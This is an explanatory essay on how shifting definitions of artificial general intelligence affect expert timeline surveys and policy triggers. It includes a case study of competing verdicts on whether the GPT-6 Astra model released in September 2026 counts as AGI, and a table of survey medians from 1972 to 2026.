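# How shifting definitions of general AI distort timeline surveys and policy thresholds

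## What people mean by general AI, and how a meaning can shift

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the common name for AI with broad human-level ability, unlike a chess engine or a spam filter, which does one thing. Researchers, companies and governments use AGI and several related terms to mark a point in AI development. Forecasters predict when AI will reach that point. Companies have written the term into contracts and safety policies, and some legislators want it in law. They do not all mean the same point, and some have changed their definitions.

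Mark Gubrud coined the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article about military technology. He meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recount in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* that Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, came up with the same phrase in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's article, and that Ben Goertzel used it as the title of a book. Legg and Goertzel meant a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, but their definition doesn't specify how well it must do them.

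That gap still causes arguments. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford declared that that year's language models were already AGIs, because a single model could take on an open-ended range of tasks. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) replied in *Position: Levels of AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, that a model must also be reliably correct. The range of tasks a system can take on is separate from how well it does them. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do little else, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a *Scientific American* article of September 2026, concluded that AGI had arrived several years earlier by some older definitions and had not arrived by others.

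### Four definitions

The best-known definition is in the charter of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Since 2018 the charter has defined AGI as “highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work”.

Surveys of AI researchers tend to ask about other terms. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers and asked most of them about one of two events. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when “unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers”. Full automation of labor (FAOL) exists “when all occupations are fully automatable”, meaning that unaided machines can do each one better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as eligibility for a jury, and the instruction for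 both events was “Think feasibility, not adoption.” The two events look nearly the same, and Grace and colleagues thought so too, so the gap between the answers (below) is hard to explain.

Transformative AI, in its short form, involves no comparison with humans. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, wrote for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and defined it as AI that brings about “a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution”. Because this leaves so much to judgment, he added a longer version that AI can satisfy in any of three ways:

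- It can do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It can perform, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up the majority of the world's full-time jobs or over half of its wages.
- It is itself the driver, as with very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons.

Karnofsky wanted a wider term than AGI, so his "transformative AI" would include a system that sped up science enormously but lacked many human abilities. Other writers use the phrase for changes on the scale of electricity. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) criticized this ambiguity in *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*.

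### The choices inside a definition

Each of these sentences depends on choices that may not be clear from its wording. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, calls these choices hidden parameters and argues that they largely determine whether a given system meets a definition. Six of them matter most for forecasts and policy. For transformative AI, the table uses the jobs-and-wages test from Karnofsky's longer definition.

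| | AGI, OpenAI charter | HLMI | FAOL | Transformative AI, jobs test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which humans | “humans” | human workers | human workers | people an employer could hire |
| Which tasks | economically valuable work | every task | every occupation | the jobs of 2016 |
| What share | most | all | all | most jobs, or over half of wages |
| At what cost | unstated | below human cost | below human cost | about human cost |
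| How much autonomy | “highly autonomous” | unaided | unaided | unaided |
| Who decides | unstated | each respondent | each respondent | each reader |

Definitions of general AI differ most in which humans they compare a system with, even within one laboratory. Morris and colleagues use adults who have the relevant skill, so they compare a model's English prose only with that of literate, fluent speakers. Their “Competent AGI” must reach at least the median of such adults on most cognitive tasks. Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The two groups are similar in everyday reading but very different in programming. Most adults cannot program at all, so even a poor system would beat the median of the representative sample. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of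 AGI*, choose a “well-educated adult”, meaning someone highly proficient across the abilities they test, not simply someone with a degree.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further and argues that "human-level" has no definite meaning, because people differ so much in ability, schooling and access to tools, and because no standard list of tasks exists. This is a good objection to using the phrase on its own, but a weaker one to a definition that specifies which people and which tasks it means, even if the choice is arbitrary.

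"Most" is also ambiguous. In an earlier survey, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) required HLMI to carry out "most human professions" as well as "a typical human" would. They later conceded that they should have said whether they meant most of the professions that exist or the professions that most people work in. One expert wrote back that they could not say what a typical human was. It is also unclear whether the charter's "economically valuable work" includes physical work. Morris and colleagues infer that OpenAI does not intend to include it, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021, but the charter's wording does not confirm this.

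A definition can make most of these choices openly. The best example is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports on a standing panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters. Its definition addresses every choice except autonomy. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, at the 2025 standard of performance, in every primarily non-physical occupation. The system must do this on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each job, and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. AGI exists when more than half the panel agrees that it does.

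Aguilera Briones takes the unusual step of including in the definition who wrote it, who certifies that a system meets it, who may revise it, and whether any of these people profit from a particular answer. A company with a financial stake in the verdict may be right about it, but that stake still bears on whether the company's definition can serve as a public standard.

### Capability, deployment and social change

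Two people can agree on every choice in the table and still give dates decades apart, because they have different stages in mind. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organization RAND, separate three:

1. Capability existence: a system with the ability exists for the first time, probably inside the company that built it.
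2. Operational deployment: people use that ability in widespread products and workflows.
3. Societal transformation onset: the effects on productivity, jobs, national security or geopolitics become large enough to measure.

Computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will arrive, while economists usually forecast its effects. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labor until 2045 may therefore both be right. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electric power. Software can spread much faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that AI will face the same delay.

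HLMI and FAOL belong to the capability stage because they include an instruction to ignore adoption. The short definition of transformative AI belongs to the last stage, but Karnofsky's jobs test depends only on what a system is *capable* of. He acknowledged that neither definition strictly implies the other. The charter's definition is harder to place. Morris and colleagues read its economic language as implying deployment, since a system earns nothing until someone uses it. They would rather define AGI by what a system could do, because law, ethics or public opinion may limit its use. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition spans two stages, since it is mostly about ability but excludes systems that developers keep in-house.

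### Four kinds of drift

Definitional drift is a change over time in what a term or test covers. It can happen whether or not the wording changes, and there are four kinds.

The simplest kind of shift is a change in wording. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, HLMI meant carrying out "most human professions" at the level of a typical human. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, it meant doing every task better and more cheaply than humans, which is a much higher bar. A definition can also disappear. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) restates OpenAI's mission to ensure that AGI benefits humanity but does not define AGI.

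A definition's meaning can also shift when its wording stays the same but the world changes. The tasks that count as “economically valuable work” change over time. *New Frontiers*, a study of eight decades of American job titles, found that most current employment is in specialties that did not exist before 1940. According to the MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, 18% of US workers between 2011 and 2023 held jobs that had appeared since 1970. If people whose tasks AI takes over move into new kinds of work, the charter's target changes too. The comparison group can also change, since a programmer with AI tools is harder to outperform than the same programmer was ten years ago. Karnofsky's “currently (in 2016)” and the 2025 standard in the Forecasting Research Institute's definition guard against such changes by fixing a year.

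A third kind of drift occurs when one word means different things in different documents. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by whether it outperforms humans at work. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) pairs that definition with a press report that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems can generate at least $100 billion in profits. Hendrycks and colleagues object to such measures because a narrow technology like the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent. Another OpenAI page, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, defines the term as “AI systems that are generally smarter than humans”, with no mention of work.

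Careful readers also confuse these definitions. Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment, although the survey told respondents to disregard adoption. They also attach Müller and Bostrom's wording of HLMI to the results of Grace and colleagues at one point. The Forecasting Research Institute's article defines AGI in two ways on a single page. Its main text sets the standard at the 90th-percentile professional, while a footnote sets it at “the top human performance” on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

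Finally, passing a test can stop showing what it once did, even if the test stays the same. The classic example is the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. An interrogator chats by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is the person. Müller and Bostrom describe a small poll at a 2009 conference on AGI whose organizers assumed that the test captured all of human intelligent behavior and nothing else. Respondents gave even odds of a machine passing the test by 2040 and of one doing Nobel-level research only five years later.

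A machine passed the Turing test much sooner. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran five-minute, three-party versions of the test. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when a prompt told it to play an introverted young person who uses slang, and 36% of the time without that persona. They made small talk in 61% of games, probed knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, and most often justified their verdicts by linguistic style. The result is strong evidence that the model could pass for a person in a short chat, but weak evidence of the general intelligence that the 2009 pollsters had in mind.

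### Median dates and triggers

Forecasts of AGI usually reach the public as a single year, the median date. This is the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of having arrived, according to an individual forecaster or a combined forecast. It is not necessarily the most likely year for AGI to arrive, and a forecaster with a median date of 2050 may still see a substantial chance of AGI by 2035.

Surveys combine people's answers in different ways. Müller and Bostrom asked each respondent for a 50% year and took the median, which was 2040. The mean was 2081 because a few people named very distant years. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three pairs of years and probabilities, fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's answers, and averaged the curves. The average curve crossed 50% in 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL.

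Some median dates are also conditional. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median date of 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100, and put the chance of that at 80%. Someone who held both views would give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). The unconditional chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. The experts' conditional forecast was 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the unconditional median date is roughly 2057.

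A trigger is a condition that, once met, brings a duty, a right or a restriction into force. For example, the OpenAI charter commits the company to stop competing with a value-aligned, safety-conscious project and start assisting it if that project comes close to building AGI first. Its example of such a condition is "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

The median date in a timeline survey can move when forecasters, or the people who pool their forecasts, change what they mean by general AI, even if nobody has changed their mind about AI itself. A shift in meaning can also make a policy commitment triggered by general AI take effect early, late or never, depending on which meaning prevails when someone has to apply it.

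Pooling forecasts that use different definitions of AGI is common. FutureSearch, which tracks how well-known forecasters revise their timelines, groups them all under one definition, the automation of most purely cognitive labor, and concedes that this is “a bit of a stretch” for some of them. Differences in definition also affect the policy threshold in OpenAI's charter. A “better-than-even chance” within two years means a median date less than two years away, so if a change in the meaning of AGI moves the forecast, it also moves the point at which OpenAI would have to help its rival.

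## One system judged by rival definitions: GPT-6 Astra in September 2026

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that can use a computer's screen, mouse and keyboard much as a person does. Greg Brockman, the company's president, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", as Axios (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". Many researchers disagreed. Both sides were judging the same model from largely the same published scores, so the dispute shows how much the verdict depends on the definition of AGI.

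Brockman's claim was more tentative than the headlines. He told reporters that people might later date the creation of AGI to about this time, and "I think it might be about this model". He left readers to decide, though he added "I think we're there", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he placed the threshold somewhere across the previous model, Astra and the next one. He had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognize as AGI.

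He didn't say which definition he had in mind, so journalists supplied three different ones that week. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) used the OpenAI charter's standard of outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. According to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI had once required a system to do *all* such work at least as well as humans. The Next Web used "generally smarter than humans".

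In March, Huang said on Lex Fridman's podcast that AGI had arrived, in the sense of an AI that could create a $1 billion company. His September post didn't mention that test, as Roytburg (2026) pointed out in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. Gil Luria, an analyst she interviewed, said that Astra could build such a company in theory, but that this remains hypothetical until somebody sees it happen. Huang's company sells the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra, and the AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether that gave him a financial reason to declare AGI.

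A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal, compared Astra with the tests researchers have proposed for AGI. The society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that nobody had run Astra on several of the proposed tests.

### Comparing Astra with skilled and educated adults

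Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, by Morris and colleagues, places systems on a grid of performance and generality instead of asking whether they are AGI. Performance has five levels. An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or slightly better, a "Competent" one reaches the median of skilled adults, "Expert" and "Virtuoso" systems reach the 90th and 99th percentiles, and a "Superhuman" system beats everyone. Generality is the range of tasks a system can take on. A separate scale describes how much autonomy people give the system. Morris and colleagues rated the leading chatbots of 2023 as Emerging AGI and thought Competent AGI came closest to what most people had previously meant by AGI.

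Astra's published scores don't place it on this grid, because they measure the share of problems solved, while the grid is based on percentiles of human performance. OpenAI reported 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which sets tasks at a computer's command line. The mathematics result is easy to interpret, since very few skilled adults could solve more than a handful of those problems. But 57.9% on Terminal-Bench could be well above or well below the median professional's score. Astra is therefore at least an Emerging AGI, and probably far past Competent in mathematics. It is not yet known whether Astra is Competent on *most* cognitive tasks, but giving the same tasks to people could answer that.

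Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI*, measure a system as psychologists measure a person. They start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which sorts human cognition into broad abilities on the basis of decades of test results, and adapt human test batteries for AI. Ten abilities count for 10% each:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
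- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving them
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero in storing long-term memories, so it couldn't keep learning from experience as a person does. Because the abilities are weighted equally, any system with that gap can score at most 90%.

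There seems to be no such score for Astra, and the memory component would be the hardest to agree on. Astra can write notes and read them later. Brockman told Stratechery that it is a detail whether a system keeps its memories in its own parameters or on a scratchpad, as long as it behaves like something that learns. Hendrycks and colleagues are stricter, arguing that a model can hide its lack of long-term memory by holding a very long text in view. An examiner who sided with Brockman and one who sided with Hendrycks might mark the same session differently.

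### Learning unfamiliar games

ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests of reasoning, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The definition comes from AI researcher François Chollet's work and doesn't count skills a system already has. The foundation's current test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so a system must work out the goal and the rules by playing. About 500 members of the public tried the games first, and ARC Prize set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it.

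Every leading model scored below 1% when the test came out, according to Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*. Astra has two scores because the foundation ran it in two harnesses. A harness is the software that shows a model the game and passes on its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both:

| | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's adapter |
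|---|---|---|
| What Astra keeps between requests | only the notes it chooses to write | its hidden reasoning too, with long histories compressed |
| Best score | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Score at the low reasoning setting | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Score with reasoning turned off | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected Astra's performance more than the amount of reasoning did. Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning than in the standard harness at maximum reasoning effort.

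Either score can be defended. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions, which Astra can't quite do. But the adapter arguably makes the comparison with humans fairer, because a person doesn't lose her train of thought between moves. Forlini's launch report gave 98.6% for Astra, which matches an adapter result, next to 7.8% for OpenAI's previous model and 30% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. If the older models ran in the standard harness, their scores should be compared with Astra's 62.7% in that harness.

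With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines even after machines could finish the games.

Even so, the foundation wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched the test, it had warned that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and the real world often has neither. So the test is mostly useful for showing that a system lacks some human ability, since a system that passes may still lack many others. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, made a similar point in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), saying that ARC-AGI-3 covers only one part of human intelligence and that there will probably never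 be a single test of generality. He confidently predicted that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't, but he did not report any.

### Paid work

Under the charter's definition, the relevant evidence is about jobs. OpenAI has a benchmark for this, GDPval, in which experienced professionals compare a model's finished work with another professional's. TechRepublic noted in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* that the launch materials left it out. Brockman instead pointed to computer use, saying that Astra fills in forms and moves through spreadsheets "often at superhuman speed". Speed at these tasks is some evidence that Astra meets the charter's standard, but the tasks fall far short of "most economically valuable work".

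A GDPval score wouldn't have settled the question either, because a job involves more than producing separate documents, and the charter also requires a system to be "highly autonomous". Aguilera Briones considers economic definitions indeterminate until there is evidence that AI is actually substituting for labor. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that the target depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. Her objection shows that the charter measures something other than intelligence, but not that its standard is unmeasurable, since labor economists routinely measure such things.

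The anecdotal evidence also needs care, because some of it concerns an earlier model. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". He had just asked GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor, to move his old playlists from iTunes to Spotify, and it finished only after he had watched over it for three hours.

### Ten hard tasks

At the end of 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and was much more optimistic about AI progress. Marcus and Brundage agreed on 10:1 odds and ten tasks that AI might or might not manage by the end of 2027. In the AGI Society's account, they would take success at eight or more as strong evidence of generality. The tasks vary enormously in difficulty:

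- Many ordinary adults can do three of them: follow a new film and know when to laugh, answer questions about a new novel, and pick up a new video game within hours.
- Four are professional work: accurate short biographies, legal briefs without invented cases, more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and the translation of mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.
- Three are achievements at the top of a field: a Pulitzer-caliber book, an Oscar-caliber screenplay and a Nobel-caliber discovery.

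Only seven of the tasks are ordinary or professional, so a system can't reach the pass mark of eight without also doing something that very few people ever do. Passing therefore requires a system well beyond a typical human, or even a typical expert. Roytburg's article presents the list as a way to make the "well-educated adult" of Hendrycks and colleagues concrete, but the bet came first, and few well-educated adults could write an Oscar-winning screenplay.

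In a comment preserved in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote when Astra launched that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*, a short news summary and a weak source, reports that Marcus credited Astra with one or two a few days later. Either count is far below eight. Marcus is also a party to the bet, and an independent judge might be more generous. For instance, Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 games is relevant to the video game task, though commercial games are much larger.

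The task about proofs also raises the question of what counts as one system. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger, unreleased model had found the proof, and Astra had formalized and verified it. The AGI Society warned against crediting Astra with the combined abilities of several systems. The warning was right, because most of the definitions in this section are about a single system, but a company's customers may not care how many models do the work.

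### Forrester's yes

The research firm Forrester looked at the same evidence and declared that AGI had arrived. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* applies criteria that Forrester had published in August 2025, so nobody can accuse the firm of choosing a definition to suit Astra. Forrester defines AGI as software that autonomously pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating with people and machines, and building its own tools. It divides AGI's arrival into four stages. In the first, a system works effectively within a specific domain, under close supervision, on related tasks that last for days.

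Forrester found that Astra builds tools, learns within a single session and collaborates unreliably, and concluded that it had reached the first stage, "competent AGI". A system at this stage works in one domain under close supervision, so it is neither general nor autonomous, though Forrester's own definition of AGI requires both. Morris and colleagues use almost the same name for a far more demanding standard, matching the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. A reader who knew one scheme and saw a headline about the other would be misled.

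Forrester also combines evidence from different setups. It credits Astra with writing its own software libraries in the middle of ARC-AGI-3 games, and mentions the 62.7% in the same sentence. Astra wrote those libraries in a third setup, in which ARC Prize gave it a place to run code. ARC Prize cautioned that results from this setup reflect the model and its tools together, and they aren't part of the 62.7%.

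Forrester accuses skeptics like Marcus of shifting the definition of AGI toward superintelligence. Marcus makes the opposite complaint in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, arguing that people who announce AGI have redefined what it historically meant. Both complaints have some merit. The pass mark in the bet is well above the level of the typical human whom Müller and Bostrom had in mind, while Forrester's first stage is much lower than the standard Gubrud set when he coined the term in 1997.

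### The verdicts side by side

| Definition | What it requires | Evidence on Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent AGI, Morris and colleagues | median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | strong scores, but no comparison with skilled adults | open |
| Psychometric score, *A Definition of AGI* | well-educated adult across ten abilities | no known score | no evidence |
| Skill acquisition, ARC Prize | learn any human skill as efficiently as humans | 62.7% or 99.9% on one kind of game | ARC Prize doesn't claim AGI |
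| OpenAI charter | outperform humans at most economically valuable work | no GDPval score at launch | open |
| Ten tasks, Marcus and Brundage | eight of ten | none to two, on reports of Marcus's own count | not met |
| First-stage AGI, Forrester | one domain, under close supervision | tools, learning within a session, some collaboration | met, according to Forrester |
| Huang's test of March 2026 | create a $1 billion company | no known case | not shown |

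Investors' behavior provides another measure that requires no definition of AGI. Halperin argues that people who expected explosive growth would push up real interest rates by roughly one percentage point for each extra point of growth. Real rates have risen by three to four points since 2021, which he attributes partly to spending on data centers, but Astra's release added very little. Roytburg also cites a study by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, in which long-term Treasury yields fell on average by more than a tenth of a point around major model releases. This evidence concerns transformative AI, not whether Astra matches human abilities.

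### Does the disagreement make AGI an empty concept?

Some researchers conclude from disputes like this one that "AGI" has no settled meaning. Johnson took that position in September. She didn't think Astra was AGI, because she thought no definition was stable enough to judge it by.

The most developed version of the argument relies on the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who wrote about "essentially contested concepts", with examples from politics, art and morality. Competent speakers never stop disagreeing about how to apply these terms, because each term both describes a thing and passes judgment on its worth. Aguilera Briones thinks that AGI shares several features of such concepts, though he doesn't claim that it meets all of Gallie's conditions. He argues as follows:

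1. Rival definitions give different verdicts on the same system.
2. They do so because they measure different things. Task performance, psychological profile and learning efficiency are, in his words, "three quantities" and not three estimates of one.
3. The choice between them depends on what people value, so more evidence about capabilities can't be relied on to end the dispute.

He applied this to the claim that the AI systems of 2024 and 2025 were already AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only a definition based on performance supported the claim.

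*Unsocial Intelligence*, by Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, also finds incompatible values in the various definitions of AGI. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a later paper by Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and others, warns of an "illusion of consensus", in which a shared word makes people think they share a goal. The paper doesn't object to all contested concepts, since disagreement can help ideas such as privacy and fairness adapt, but it recommends that researchers pursue several specific goals instead of AGI.

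Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, replies to arguments of this kind that a vague destination can be clear from afar and become unclear only on arrival. For example, someone driving to a large city knows from a hundred miles away which way to go and that they haven't arrived. At the outskirts, two passengers may disagree about whether they are in the city yet, but their disagreement doesn't show that the city doesn't exist.

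This is a good answer to the claim that AGI is an empty concept. A spam filter meets none of the definitions in the table, while a system that outperformed the best human at every task, including learning new ones and running companies, would meet practically all of them. The definitions disagree only about systems in between, such as Astra. Irving's picture also fits Brockman's experience of expecting a single moment and getting a blur.

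Aguilera Briones's first premise is weaker for Astra than the September debate suggested. Astra clearly met only the least demanding definition in the table. Several entries are blank because nobody had taken the measurement. Part of the disagreement therefore came from missing evidence, and could be reduced by giving Astra the psychometric battery, publishing its GDPval score or testing professionals on the same benchmarks.

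His second premise holds up better, and Irving's reply doesn't refute it. Irving assumes that the definitions describe one goal with vague boundaries. If they measure different quantities, they describe several goals, which may look like one only because they are still far off. The time between reaching them depends on how unevenly AI improves. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero for long-term memory storage. If that unevenness persists, AI could meet one definition many years before another. If the gaps close at about the same time, the definitions will agree again fairly soon, and the dispute over Astra will have been about a difference of a year or two.

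A vague term is much less of a problem for a forecaster than for a lawyer. Someone who predicted in 2016 that AGI was decades away didn't need a precise definition, since a year or two either way hardly mattered. But a contract or law that depends on AGI has to be applied when AGI arrives, and Irving concedes that things become unclear at that point.

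## What expert surveys have asked, and how the wording moves the date

AI researchers have been estimating when machines will match people since at least 1972, and almost every survey has described the target differently. When the date changes between surveys, the researchers may have changed their minds, different researchers may have answered, or the question may have changed. The wording affects the date, but the effect is hard to predict from the definitions. In one survey, two events that look almost identical got median dates 69 years apart. Across other surveys, some clearly harder definitions got about the same date as easier ones.

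### Half a century of questions

In 1973 the British AI researcher Donald Michie reported a poll from the previous year that asked 67 British and American computer scientists how many years remained until “computing exhibiting intelligence at adult human level”. Müller and Bostrom reprint the answers as percentages, but the figures add up to only 62, so they are probably numbers of people. On that reading, one person said 10 years, 17 said 20, 19 said 50 and 25 said more than 50. The median was 50 years, or 2022, according to *AI Timeline Surveys*, a list kept by the research group AI Impacts. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Michie wrote little else about the method, and his phrase left each respondent to decide what adult intelligence includes.

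AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, marked fifty years since the workshop there that launched the field. Participants voted on when machines would be able to “simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence”. Of the 123 answers, 19% named a date within 50 years, 41% said later and 41% said never. On another question that day, about half the voters (44 of 89) thought that within 50 years people would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought on a machine. The two results are consistent, since understanding how to build something comes before building it, and thought is only one aspect of intelligence. But a journalist could have reported either as the experts' forecast for human-level AI.

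Müller and Bostrom wanted a more concrete question for their 2012–13 survey. They avoided "artificial general intelligence" and similar phrases because they thought these might tie the questionnaire to particular groups or opinions. Instead, they coined the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which had to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median date respondents gave for HLMI was 2040.

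That date depends partly on who answered. Toby Walsh's *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI researchers, while 72 came from an AGI conference and might be expected to think AGI was near. The conference group's median was 2040, the same as the overall median. The medians for the other three groups were 2048, 2050 and 2050.

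In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) kept the name HLMI for a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers but set a much harder standard, under which machines had to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They noted that surveys with easier definitions should produce earlier dates, other things being equal. Their own date, 2061, was 21 years later than Müller and Bostrom's, but the two surveys also asked different groups of people. The difference falls to 11 years if the comparison is only with Müller and Bostrom's 29 leading researchers, who had said 2050.

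*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2019) reports a 2018 survey of people at three AI conferences about when AI would be able to automate the tasks that humans are currently paid to do. The median forecast gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to automate 90% of those tasks within 25 years and 99% within 50. Raising the threshold from 90% to 99% doubled the forecast time, so the date depends heavily on whether a definition requires “almost all” tasks or all of them.

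*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a late 2019 survey that changed the wording again. The survey asked about *human-level* machine intelligence, also shortened to HLMI, which required machines to outperform the median person paid to do a task on more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, with no cost condition. This standard is easier than the 2016 one in every respect, yet the median date was 2060, compared with 2058 when Zhang and colleagues reanalyzed the 2016 answers with their own method.

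In 2019, the researchers also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016, using the old, harder definition. They could match 49 of them to their earlier answers. The year in which this group's combined forecast reached 50% moved from 2062 to 2076, but the 14-year shift was not statistically significant.

These results have two plausible explanations. Researchers may have come to expect slower progress, as the 49 apparently did, while the easier definition brought the main sample's date back to where it had been. In that case, the new wording moved the date about 16 years earlier, from 2076 to 2060. Or beliefs may hardly have changed, in which case the wording made no difference and the shift among the 49 was due to chance. A sample of 49 is too small to show which explanation is right. But the steady headline date isn't good evidence that beliefs were steady, because the definition changed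 between surveys.

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reused the 2016 questions almost unchanged, and the 2023 survey used them again. These three surveys form the only long series here with consistent wording.

| Year | Who answered | What had to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972, Michie | 67 computer scientists | “computing exhibiting intelligence at adult human level” | 2022 |
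| 2006, AI@50 | 123 conference participants | machines simulate “every other aspect of human intelligence” as well as learning | after 2056 |
| 2012–13, Müller and Bostrom | 170 people in four groups | HLMI: “carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human” | 2040 |
| 2016, Grace and colleagues | 259 researchers | HLMI: “accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers” | 2061 |
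| same survey | 97 researchers | FAOL: “all occupations are fully automatable” | 2138 |
| 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues | people at three AI conferences | AI can automate 90% of the tasks humans are paid to do | 2043 |
| same survey | same | the same, for 99% of tasks | 2068 |
| 2019, Zhang and colleagues | 289 researchers | over 90% of economically relevant tasks, “better than the median human paid to do that task” | 2060 |
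| same survey | 49 respondents from 2016 | HLMI, 2016 wording | 2076 |
| 2022, Grace and colleagues | 461 researchers | HLMI, 2016 wording | 2060 |
| same survey | 202 researchers | FAOL, 2016 wording | 2164 |
| 2023, Grace and colleagues | 1,714 researchers | HLMI, 2016 wording | 2047 |
| same survey | 774 researchers | FAOL, 2016 wording | 2116 |
| 2026, Forecasting Research Institute | panel of AI experts | AGI: beat “the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation” | 2050, if it happens by 2100 |

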